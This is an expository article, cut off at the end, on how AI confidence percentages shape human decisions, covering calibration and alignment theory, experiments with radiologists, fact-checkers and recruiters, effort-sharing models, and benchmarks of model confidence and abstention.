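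If 70% means a seven-in-ten chance whatever the officer thought beforehand, and every other number is equally accurate, then a higher number always means a higher chance. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove an approximate version, in which calibration to within $\alpha/2$ at every level of user confidence ensures alignment to within $\alpha$. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, a system that shows 60% when the true rate is 50% for doubtful users and 70% for confident ones is miscalibrated for both groups, but a higher number can still mean a higher chance.

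Multicalibration has practical drawbacks. The system has to know the user's confidence before it answers, and asking for a judgement first can change how people rely on the advice. It also needs past cases at every level of user confidence. In the method that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analyse, the number of cases required grows slightly faster than the number of levels and is larger when some levels are rare, and halving the permitted error quadruples it.

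The user faces a further difficulty because the new number already includes her own opinion. The officer who sees 70% should therefore believe 70%. If she lowers it because the applicant left her unsure, she counts her doubts twice.

The data on the four tasks are a first hint that alignment matters in practice. In the city photograph task, the researchers found only one violation of alignment, and this was the only task in which people with AI help did better than the AI alone. The largest violations, up to 0.30, came in the income task. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and one success out of four is weak evidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advised caution and called for an experiment that varied alignment within a single task.

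### A card game with adjustable alignment

Two years later, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) ran that experiment in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, recruiting 703 people online for a card game. In each of 24 rounds, the game drew one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, stated how confident they were that the drawn card was red, and guessed its colour. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red, given as a percentage, and could revise their guess. They gained a point, worth 12 pence, for each correct final guess and lost a point for each wrong one.

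The AI was calibrated by design. For each percentage it could show, there were two piles, one with more red cards than stated and one with fewer by the same amount, so the average was correct. The researchers adjusted alignment by choosing which 21 cards people saw. In the first group, black cards were more likely to appear if the pile had more red than the AI indicated, and red cards were more likely to appear if it had less. This made alignment poor, because among piles with the same AI percentage, participants tended to feel surer of red when there was less of it. The second group saw a selection with the opposite bias, which exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's number, and the third saw an unbiased selection. The fourth group saw the same kind of cards as the first, but with AI percentages that the researchers had multicalibrated using the games of 302 other participants.

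In the preprint, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez list the errors for each group, with calibration error measured on the games people actually played:

| Cards shown to participants | Largest alignment error | Average alignment error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased away from the AI's number | 0.10 | 0.00065 | 0.090 |
| Unbiased | 0.06 | 0.00030 | 0.055 |
| Biased towards the AI's number | 0.20 | 0.00693 | 0.036 |
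| Biased towards it, AI multicalibrated | 0.12 | 0.00236 | 0.033 |

Of the three groups with the original AI, the one with the lowest calibration error had the worst alignment. Anyone choosing by calibration error alone would have picked that group's set-up.

The researchers then checked how often the final guess was the best one, meaning the colour that made up most of the pile. Participants whose first guess was wrong ended on the best guess more often in the two better-aligned groups, by at least 15 percentage points. When the first guess was already the best one, better alignment made little difference, and the rates were 1 and 2 percentage points lower.

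The gain of 0.15 is large, but the groups differed in more than alignment. In the badly aligned group, the cards pulled people towards the AI's number, so when the AI pointed to the wrong colour, the cards often did too. This gave the AI less chance to correct a bad first guess. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez report that the AI and the first guess disagreed more often in the better-aligned groups. The best possible monotone rule would also have scored almost the same in every group, so the theorem, which concerns the best a monotone user could do, can't explain most of the difference. Part of the benefit probably came from having an AI whose errors differed from the participant's own.

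The fourth group is a cleaner test, because only the AI's numbers changed. Multicalibration raised the rate of best guesses by just 0.02 after both good and bad first guesses, and the evidence was strong only for the good ones. The researchers suspect that their correction was too coarse. It used five bins at each of four levels of user confidence, so it could show only 20 different values, and they expect finer bins or more data to help. The instructions may also have limited the gain. Participants were told that the AI saw all the cards but might make mistakes. They weren't told that its number now took account of their own confidence, so they had no reason to stop mixing in their own view.

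The task is also artificial, since it needs no expertise and the researchers deliberately gave some people misleading evidence. The experiment shows that a calibrated AI can be more or less useful depending on what its users already believe, but it doesn't show how often misalignment this severe occurs at work.

### Alignment makes a signal easier to learn

Even an aligned signal is of little use until the user knows where to set her cut-offs. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, studied how much she loses while she finds out. They measure this by regret, the total payoff lost over $T$ decisions compared with always using the best rule. If $|H|$ is the number of levels of user confidence and $|B|$ the number of levels the system can show, then ignoring constant factors:

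$$\text{in general, regret can be at least } \sqrt{|H|\,|B|\,T}$$

$$\text{with perfect alignment, it need be at most } \sqrt{|H|\,T\log T}$$

The second formula doesn't depend on the number of system levels. Suppose the officer distinguishes four levels of her own confidence and the system shows ten. Without alignment, she can't reliably use outcomes at one combination to judge another, so she has to learn about all 40 separately. With alignment, she needs to learn only four cut-offs, such as "when I'm doubtful, approve above 70%". Each outcome is also evidence about many possible cut-offs. If she is doubtful about an applicant the system marks 80%, and the applicant defaults, that counts against every cut-off below 80%.

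Finer displays are therefore easier to learn when the signal is aligned. Increasing the number of displayed levels from ten to a hundred multiplies the general lower limit by about 3.2, the square root of ten, but leaves the aligned upper limit unchanged. Corvelo Benz and colleagues also show that the aligned limit does not depend on the number of user levels if that number is small enough relative to the number of decisions.

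These results assume that the system stays the same and that the user gets full feedback, meaning she learns the outcome of every case whatever she decides. A doctor deciding whether to start an antibiotic before the laboratory results arrive gets full feedback, because the results come either way. The loan officer does not, because she never learns whether an applicant she refused would have repaid. Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave open how much alignment helps without full feedback.

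The learner in these proofs is an algorithm with perfect memory, and a person learning from one case at a time may do much worse. Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested several algorithms on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Those that looked only for cut-offs lost less than one that learned every combination separately, except in the income task. Alignment was imperfect in these data but usually good enough that, at each level of user confidence, the chance of the event rose roughly with the AI's number. Where the order is badly wrong, a learner that looks only for cut-offs will keep missing better rules. In the loan example, it would get at most 70% of decisions right and never find the rule that gets 80%.

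### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

Alignment ensures that sensible cut-offs exist, but a user may still choose the wrong ones. An experiment with professional radiologists shows how this can happen. The experiment first appeared in a working paper, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), and a revised manuscript dated August 2026 gives the results (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, so its accuracy is a poor guide to that of current systems. The experiment is still useful for understanding how experts combine a machine's probability with their own.

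The researchers asked 227 radiologists to assess cases drawn from 324 patient records. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and sometimes also the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Of the 227, 159 saw each patient only once. Another 33 assessed each patient with all four combinations of information, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. The remaining 35 assessed each patient first without the AI and then with it. The researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer, because many of the medical conditions have no definitive test.

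The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its prediction with a radiologist's own would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that the patient did not have the condition. Blackwell's theorem implies that the radiologists were not updating correctly.

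To find the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how a radiologist's estimate changes, using log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

$$\text{log-odds with AI} = w_A \times \text{evidence from AI} + w_H \times \text{log-odds without AI}$$

For someone who updates correctly, both weights are 1, and she counts only what the AI's evidence adds to what she already knows. In the best-fitting model, $w_A$ was 0.26 and $w_H$ was 0.88, and the AI's evidence counted as independent of the radiologist's own. The radiologists therefore gave the AI too little weight and overlooked that its evidence came from the same X-ray as theirs.

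The second error can push an estimate the wrong way. Suppose the AI gives a 20% chance of a condition that fewer than 20% of patients have, and that this evidence, taken alone, doubles the odds of the condition. But the radiologist has already seen a suspicious shadow and puts the chance at 40%. If the condition were present, she should expect the AI to give a higher number for an X-ray like this one, so its 20% is evidence against the condition. If that evidence should halve the odds, her estimate should fall from 40% to 25%, but with the fitted weights and the mistaken assumption of independence, it rises to 46%.

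The researchers found this pattern in the data. In 22.5% of assessments, treating the AI as independent would have shifted the estimate in the wrong direction, and the AI's help increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25%, it would have shifted the estimate in the right direction without overstating the evidence, and the error fell by 0.095. In the rest, the shift would have been in the right direction but too strong, and the error rose by 0.032. Giving the AI too little weight could not have caused this harm on its own, because underreacting to a signal is never worse than having no signal. The results also held when the researchers recalibrated the radiologists' own estimates, so the radiologists' poor calibration does not explain them.

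Alignment would not prevent this error. Even if the chance of disease rises with both the AI's number and the radiologist's own, as alignment requires, she can still put too much or too little weight on the AI's number for a particular patient. Multicalibration could help because the system would combine the two numbers for her, but only if she accepted the result without adding her own view again.

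Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, hospitals should give most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help. However, 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. In later analyses that Agarwal and colleagues cite, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. Martin (2026) found larger gains among radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy.

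Moehring proposed a different remedy in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Developers could train an AI to focus on information that people aren't using, which would make the assumption of independence true. Such an AI might be less accurate on its own than one trained on all the available information, but the radiologist could combine its prediction with her own without counting the same evidence twice.

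## Theory and tests: how effort on one side changes effort on the other

The examples so far treat the quality of the signal and the user's care in reading it as fixed, but both take effort. A developer who wants accurate percentages has to test the system on many questions with known answers. A user who wants to benefit from them has to look at the number, think about what it means and perhaps check the answer. Each side's effort can depend on what it expects the other to do, so a better signal may make users more careful or less.

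### Why both sides may do too little

Dewatripont and Tirole (2004), in *Modes of Communication*, built an economic model of this problem. A sender recommends an action, and a receiver decides whether to take it. The sender chooses how much effort $x$ to put into explaining, and the receiver chooses how much effort $y$ to put into understanding. Each pays for their own effort. The chance that the receiver ends up understanding is

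$$p = xy$$

Communication fails if either the explainer or the reader makes no effort. Their efforts are therefore strategic complements, meaning that the harder one side works, the more the other gains by working hard. For example, careful reading is wasted on a muddled explanation. If each side expects no effort from the other, neither has a reason to make any.

Both sides also have an incentive to free-ride. Each bears the full burden of its own effort but ignores the benefit to the other side, so when the receiver has to understand the message to act, both put in less effort than would be best for the two together. This happens even if they want exactly the same outcome.

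In *Communication and Influence*, Calvó-Armengol, de Martí and Prat (2011) found the same pattern in groups of any size. In their model, people with separate information want to coordinate their actions, and speaking and listening precisely both take effort. The two are again strategic complements, and people do too little of both. If they were equally hard, a planner would have people put equal effort into each. Left to themselves, people in groups of more than two put less effort into speaking than into listening, because a listener can use what she learns in her own decision, while a speaker gains only through what the listener does. The model rules out lying and fits colleagues better than a company and its customers.

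### Trust that replaces reading

A student has to understand a lesson to use it, but a shopper can follow a salesperson's recommendation without understanding the reasons. The tenant can likewise act on "ten days" without knowing any housing law. Dewatripont and Tirole show that more trust can leave the receiver worse off in decisions like hers.

Suppose she gains 1 by following good advice, loses 3 by following bad advice and gets 0 by ignoring it. She will follow advice without reading the explanation only if the advice has more than a 75% chance of being good. If the chance is just below 75%, the sender has to convince her, so the sender explains and she reads. If she understands the explanation half the time, she gains about 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, minus the effort of reading. If the chance is just above 75%, she accepts the advice anyway, and the sender stops explaining because an explanation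 could only lead her to reject it. Her expected gain drops to about 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.

This result assumes that the sender doesn't know whether the advice is good for the receiver. A sender who does know may have to keep explaining, because the receiver could take a missing explanation as a warning.

Dewatripont and Tirole also consider cues, which are pieces of information about the sender's credibility, such as a track record, rather than the advice itself. A discouraging cue reduces effort on the explanation, because reading it is less likely to be worthwhile. An encouraging cue increases effort on both sides, and so complements explanation, unless it is so encouraging that the receiver accepts the advice unread. Then both sides stop making an effort, and the cue substitutes for explanation.

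A confidence percentage is like a cue because it shows how much to trust an answer but not why. If the comparison holds, the tenant would skip an answer marked 20%, study one marked 60% and accept one marked 99% without reading further.

### When a better system makes users work more, and when less

Multiplying the two efforts is an assumption, and a different one reverses the result. Suppose success is worth 0.5 to the user and effort $y$ costs her $y^2/2$. If success requires both efforts, she maximises $0.5xy - y^2/2$ and chooses $y = 0.5x$. Now suppose either effort can be enough, as when the final answer is right if the system gets it right or the user catches the mistake. The chance of success is then

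$$1-(1-x)(1-y)$$

and she chooses $y = 0.5(1-x)$. With invented values for the system's effort, the two cases look like this:

| | System's effort | User's effort | Chance of success | Chance if the user's effort had stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both efforts needed | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | |
| | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Either effort can be enough | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.56 | |
| | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

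When both efforts are necessary, doubling the system's effort leads the user to double hers, which makes success four times as likely. But she is still free-riding. If success were also worth 0.5 to the developer, the best effort for the two of them together would be 0.8, which would double the chance of success again, to 0.64. When either effort can be enough, the user cuts her effort from 1/3 to 0.2 as the system improves. This loses 30% of the gain the better system would have brought if her effort had stayed the same.

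When the stakes are higher, the user's cutback in effort can outweigh the system's improvement. If success is worth 0.8 to the user and the system contributes nothing, her effort is 0.8 and she succeeds 80% of the time. If the system's effort rises to 0.375, she cuts hers to 0.5 and success falls to 69%. She is still better off, because she values the saved effort more than the lost accuracy. Someone else who depends on her, such as an employer or a patient, gets less accurate answers without saving any effort.

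The kind of effort determines which case applies. Looking at a confidence signal resembles the first case, since an uninformative signal isn't worth reading and a good one doesn't help a user who ignores it. Checking the answer itself resembles the second. A better signal could therefore lead the tenant to look at the percentage more often and call the court less often.

Users who cut back on checking may be making a sensible choice. According to *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a user does best to accept an AI's answer when

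$$P_{\mathrm{AI}} > P_{\mathrm{H}} - \frac{\text{cost of working it out herself}}{\text{difference in value between right and wrong}}$$

where $P_{\mathrm{AI}}$ and $P_{\mathrm{H}}$ are the chances that the AI and the user are right. If she is right 65% of the time and the work costs a tenth of what is at stake, she should accept any answer with more than a 55% chance of being right. *When Thinking Pays Off* classes this as over-reliance. That is correct if accuracy is all that counts, but not if the "best expected result" includes her time.

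An employer can pay workers for accuracy to get them to check the AI's output. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that the cost of sustaining any given level of effort this way grows without limit as the AI improves, because fewer errors are left to catch.

The user can respond only to the reliability she perceives. In the second case, if the system's true contribution rises from 1/3 to 0.4 but an overconfident display makes her think it is 0.9, she cuts her effort to 0.05 and success falls from 56% to 43%. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, derive a similar result for workers who divide limited time among projects. If workers judge the AI's ability correctly, a more capable AI always raises their total output. If they overrate it, they can withdraw so much effort from each project that total output falls as the AI improves over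 some range. If they underrate it, output still rises, but more slowly.

### A test with fact-checkers

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured how people's effort and accuracy change with an AI's confidence. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct judgement, plus a chance to win $20 that was higher the more accurate they were. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, estimated the probability that each statement was true without searching the web, and the researchers calibrated its estimates. In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the calibrated probabilities.

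The central quantity is $V(x)$, the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing that the AI gives it probability $x$ of being true. Someone who always chose the answer the AI considers more likely would be right with probability $x$ or $1-x$, whichever is larger. Where $V(x)$ is below this probability, the AI should decide alone.

Whether to show people exact numbers also depends on the shape of $V$. Suppose a designer takes equal numbers of statements at 40% and 60% and shows 50% for all of them. Accuracy changes from the average of $V(0.4)$ and $V(0.6)$ to $V(0.5)$. If the graph of $V$ curves upwards like a bowl, this blurring never helps. If people reduce their effort enough when the AI is confident, the curve can bend the other way, and a vaguer signal can then produce better decisions.

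On average, participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. When the AI's prediction was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, well above the 50% expected from chance. But when it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had copied it, because they moved too little towards its prediction (under-response). Accuracy plotted against the AI's prediction formed a roughly bowl-shaped curve, so it was best to show people the AI's exact numbers.

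People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% probability of being true than when it gave 50%. Some of that difference may be because the statements were easier, since people who worked without the AI's predictions also did better on statements where the AI was confident. A second stage, in September 2024, allows a cleaner comparison. Another 2,000 people judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five arrangements, including one with the AI's predictions and one without. Seeing the predictions reduced the average time per statement from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds. The reduction was 7.0 seconds when the AI's probability was above 75%, 4.4 seconds when it was below 25%, and 1.0 second in between, which could be due to chance.

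Effort therefore fell where the AI was confident, as in the case where either side's effort can be enough, but this did little damage. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the quality of the evidence people gathered themselves, separately from what the AI told them. The chance that this evidence alone would point to the right answer fell by 0.1 percentage points overall, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 2.7 points for statements that the AI rated below 25%.

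Participants' overconfidence in their own evidence did more harm than misjudging how much weight to give the AI. The researchers estimated that correcting the overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight would add only 0.1. Of the statements that participants called certainly false, 29% were true. The radiologists who worked with CheXpert instead gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better than amateurs do but be less open to advice. The fact-checkers checked less when the AI was confident and still overruled it too often.

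### Why showing the predictions added so little

The second stage compared having people decide everything with letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without predictions | 68.9% |
| People, with predictions | 72.3% |
| AI on confident cases, people on the rest without predictions | 74.7% |
| AI on confident cases, people on the rest with predictions | 74.9% |

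If a person has to make every decision, the AI's predictions are clearly useful. Once the AI decides the cases it is confident about, showing people its predictions for the rest adds 0.2 points, which could be chance. People are left with cases where the AI's prediction is between roughly one third and two thirds, and a prediction in that range contains little information. $V$ is nearly flat there, so people do about as well whether they see 45% or 60%. The informative predictions are near 0% and 100%, where people would have done better to copy the AI.

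Even the best statistical combination of the AI's number and people's own reported probabilities reached only 75.3%. Participants across the two stages scored 73.3%, about two points lower, when they saw the AI's predictions and decided every case themselves. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about captured nearly all of that gain without any training for participants.

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using people's measured responses from 2024. With web access, the model alone was right on 86.4% of the statements. The best arrangement would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people decided every case after seeing the model's predictions, accuracy would be 83.0%, more than three points lower than the model alone. The model's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%,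 because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

### What would break the assumption

These calculations assume that $V(x)$ stays the same whatever else the system discloses and however it words the signal. This means a person who sees 70% must be right equally often whether the AI's estimate was 70% or the designer pooled equal numbers of statements at 50% and 90%.

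Shared evidence can break this assumption. In the extreme case, a person has exactly the same information as the AI. If the AI displays "50%" because that information doesn't indicate whether a statement is true, the person can only guess and is right half the time. If the same "50%" instead covers a mix of statements that the information shows to be true and statements it shows to be false, the person can tell them apart and is always right. The fact-checkers' evidence overlapped little with the AI's, while a radiologist and an AI reading the same X-ray come closer to the extreme case.

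The assumption would also fail if people responded to the wording of a signal as well as to its probability, or if their effort on one case depended on what the system did with the others. It held up well in the fact-checking experiment, where forecasts from the first stage were within 1.6 percentage points of the results for all five arrangements. The largest error was for people working without predictions, who scored 68.9% against a forecast of 67.3%, probably because statements on which the AI was confident were also somewhat easier for people.

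Agarwal and colleagues used the same method to examine an obvious remedy for under-response, exaggerating the AI's confidence. A designer might show 100% for every statement at 75% or above and 0% for every statement at 32% or below. If people kept responding as before, accuracy would be 74.7%. Once they learned what the exaggerated numbers meant, accuracy would be 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% with the original numbers, because the exaggeration merges confidence levels that people could otherwise tell apart.

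### A better AI for recruiters

An earlier experiment, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), found a larger effect on effort. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants each. The applications used data from an international skills test, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters had an AI that was right about 85% of the time, others had one that was right about 75% of the time, and all knew which they had. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and made slightly worse judgements. The difference in accuracy was statistically clear only on a ten-point measure that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it.

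Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated plain accuracy as about 72% with no AI, 75% with the weaker AI and 74% with the better one. Recruiters who copied the better AI would have scored 85%. The actual recruiters lost about 11 points by overruling it, so if anything they relied on it too little. The descriptions they read differed in wording as well as in the percentage, with one saying the AI had performed "very well" and the other only "well", so the experiment can't isolate the effect of accuracy. It is better evidence that people put in less effort when they believe the AI is good than that a better AI leads to worse decisions.

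### Who pays and who benefits

In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the sender gains the same amount whenever the receiver accepts the advice, and the receiver bears the loss if the advice is bad. Their examples include consumers who respond to advertising or a salesperson. An AI company in the same position would pay to make its confidence signals clear, and its customers would spend time reading. The company would have no reason to keep paying for clear signals if customers already accepted its answers without reading them.

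The model also suggests that a company would put more effort into an explanation if customers could see how clear it was before deciding how closely to read it, because clarity would draw them in. The company would also work harder at first if there were going to be later exchanges, because an early success makes customers more willing to listen. But a company that hopes for acceptance without scrutiny may bury the important facts under minor ones, as patent applicants do when they cite masses of barely relevant patents. The idea that careful customers lead AI companies to build better signals remains a theoretical prediction, because Agarwal and colleagues and Dell'Acqua both fixed the AI's quality in advance and observed only how people responded.

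In Qi and Wang's model, the user is an employee. The firm pays to run the AI, and the worker decides how much effort to add. A worker who overrates the AI takes on too many projects with too little care, so the firm gains by correcting the mistake. A worker who underrates it takes more care over fewer projects, which also lowers the firm's cost of running the AI. Correcting that worker's belief can reduce the firm's profit, so an employer may prefer workers who trust the AI less than it deserves.

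## Tests of systems alone: how well current models signal their confidence

Most of the percentages in the examples so far were invented. To measure how good a real system's confidence signal is, researchers test the system without users. They collect its answers to questions they can grade, record the confidence attached to each answer, and compute calibration and discrimination. Discrimination matters more to a skilled user because she can correct consistent miscalibration herself.

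### Where the signal comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, turn these token probabilities into a confidence score by averaging them over the set $A$ of tokens in the answer:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} P(y_t \mid \text{question and text so far})$$

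If the tenant's chatbot gives "ten" a probability of 0.80 and "days" 0.98, the score is 0.89. The method needs only one run, but it measures how likely the words are given everything the model has already written. A reasoning model writes out its working first, and that working usually contains the answer, so the final words get a high probability whether or not they are right. Companies often withhold token probabilities from customers, which limits the method mostly to models that anyone can download.

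Sampling avoids that restriction. Suppose the chatbot answers the tenant's question ten times, saying "ten days" seven times, "five days" twice and "thirty days" once. The agreement score for "ten days" is 70%. A refinement from 2023, semantic entropy, first groups answers that mean the same thing and then computes $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ over the groups' shares $p_k$. The result here is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten runs agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Sampling takes ten runs instead of one, and it works poorly when it is hard to tell whether two answers match, as with a page of legal advice.

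In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Repeating the question revealed the inconsistency, while any one of the dates on its own would have looked like a known fact.

The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that the percentage is just more generated text, and that training teaches a model to imitate how people talk about their confidence, which need not match how often the model is right. This objection is probably too sweeping. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites experiments in which models computed the stated figure while producing the answer, and the figure reflected more than the token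 probabilities. It also cites evidence that models represent their chance of being right separately from the confidence they state, so the stated confidence can be far off even when the internal representation is informative. Small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) do worst, stating near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

Liu and Cohan found that hedging phrases track a model's internal confidence only loosely. Abstention is an even coarser signal, since the model either answers or doesn't. A user who reads "I don't know" can't tell whether the withheld answer had a 10% or a 45% chance of being right.

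### Stated percentages in 2026

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them attach a percentage to every answer. Some questions needed calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

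They scored the percentages with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence $p_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. Someone who guessed at random among four options and always reported 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, both at 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, at 0.367, although it was one of the newest Google models in the test.

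The Brier score (lower is better) mixes accuracy, calibration and discrimination, so equal scores can come from different confidence signals. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143. Its actual score was 28% better. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right 70.5% of the time and scored 0.105, about 50% better than the 0.208 that constant confidence of 70.5% would have given. We can't tell from the Brier score alone whether the volunteer improved more because their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better or because Gemini lost more through miscalibration.

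Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence covered the whole range and clearly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Its percentages were somewhat too low in all four categories, which a user could learn to correct for. Flash-Lite's percentages nearly all fell close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, which gives a user few levels to work with.

Some of the differences between companies have little to do with confidence. When a model refused to answer, ffrench-Constant and colleagues picked an option at random and recorded a confidence of 25%. Most refusals on the book questions were refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. The OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models refused most often, so their scores partly reflect a policy on quotation.

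### Abstention in the newest models

A test that penalises wrong answers gives better figures for the latest models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced this test, a set of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, for the testing company Artificial Analysis. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for declining. The net score is the average points per question, times 100. The company also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right.

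Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision from October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy, puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 follows with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers, 68%. The published figures are enough to work out how the first and third differ:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Right when it answers | Hallucination rate |
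|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% | 69% |

(The rows are rounded, and the last column but one leaves out partial answers.)

Which model is more useful depends on how many of the questions it leaves unanswered the user can get right herself. If she accepts every answer the model gives and gets a share $u$ of the remaining questions right, she can expect about 59 + 37$u$ right answers per hundred with Carbon and 68 + 10$u$ with Fable. Carbon is better for her once $u$ exceeds roughly 35%. If she can look up every unanswered question, she ends with about 95 right answers using Carbon and 78 using Fable, although Fable answers more questions correctly on its own.

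A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and nobody would see whether the answers it withheld were right. Comparing two versions gives better evidence. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Declining questions at random would have lowered accuracy by removing right answers along with wrong ones, so Astra either declined mostly questions it would have got wrong or had learned enough new facts to make up for the loss.

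Progress has been fast but uneven. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that in November 2025 only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best had 13. In July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor's net score by 7 points, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when it was unsure. A buyer who looked only at the net score would have missed that the model's declining to answer had become a weaker signal.

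### How training spoils the signal

Some false answers are a result of the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. They show that, roughly,

$$\text{rate of errors in generated text} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{rate of errors in telling valid from invalid statements}$$

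Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't tell whether a birthday is correct if it has hardly seen it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. The result applies to models that fit their training text well. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would fit that text poorly.

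Later training could teach the model to decline such questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because most tests that developers compete on give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model reliably answers 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it declines the other 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it scores 64 on average and gives 36 false answers. If each wrong answer lost a point, guessing would lower its average score to 28.

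More generally, if a wrong answer costs $k$ points, answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds

$$\frac{k}{1+k}$$

This threshold is zero on an ordinary test, 50% on AA-Omniscience, and 75% if a wrong answer loses three points. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, since a few extra hallucination tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing. They show that the incentive to guess exists but don't measure how much of today's overconfidence it produced.

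Preference training can add to the problem. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. If they prefer answers that sound sure, the model's answers will sound surer without becoming more accurate. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite evidence from 2024 that this training distorts internal probabilities, and Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that, in models trained this way, stated percentages were better calibrated than token probabilities. In the 2026 results, stated percentages ranged from slightly too low to far too high, so current training doesn't always produce overconfidence.

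### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which again makes a guess as good as knowledge whenever it happens to be right. Damani and colleagues changed the reward. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), repeats these steps over thousands of questions:

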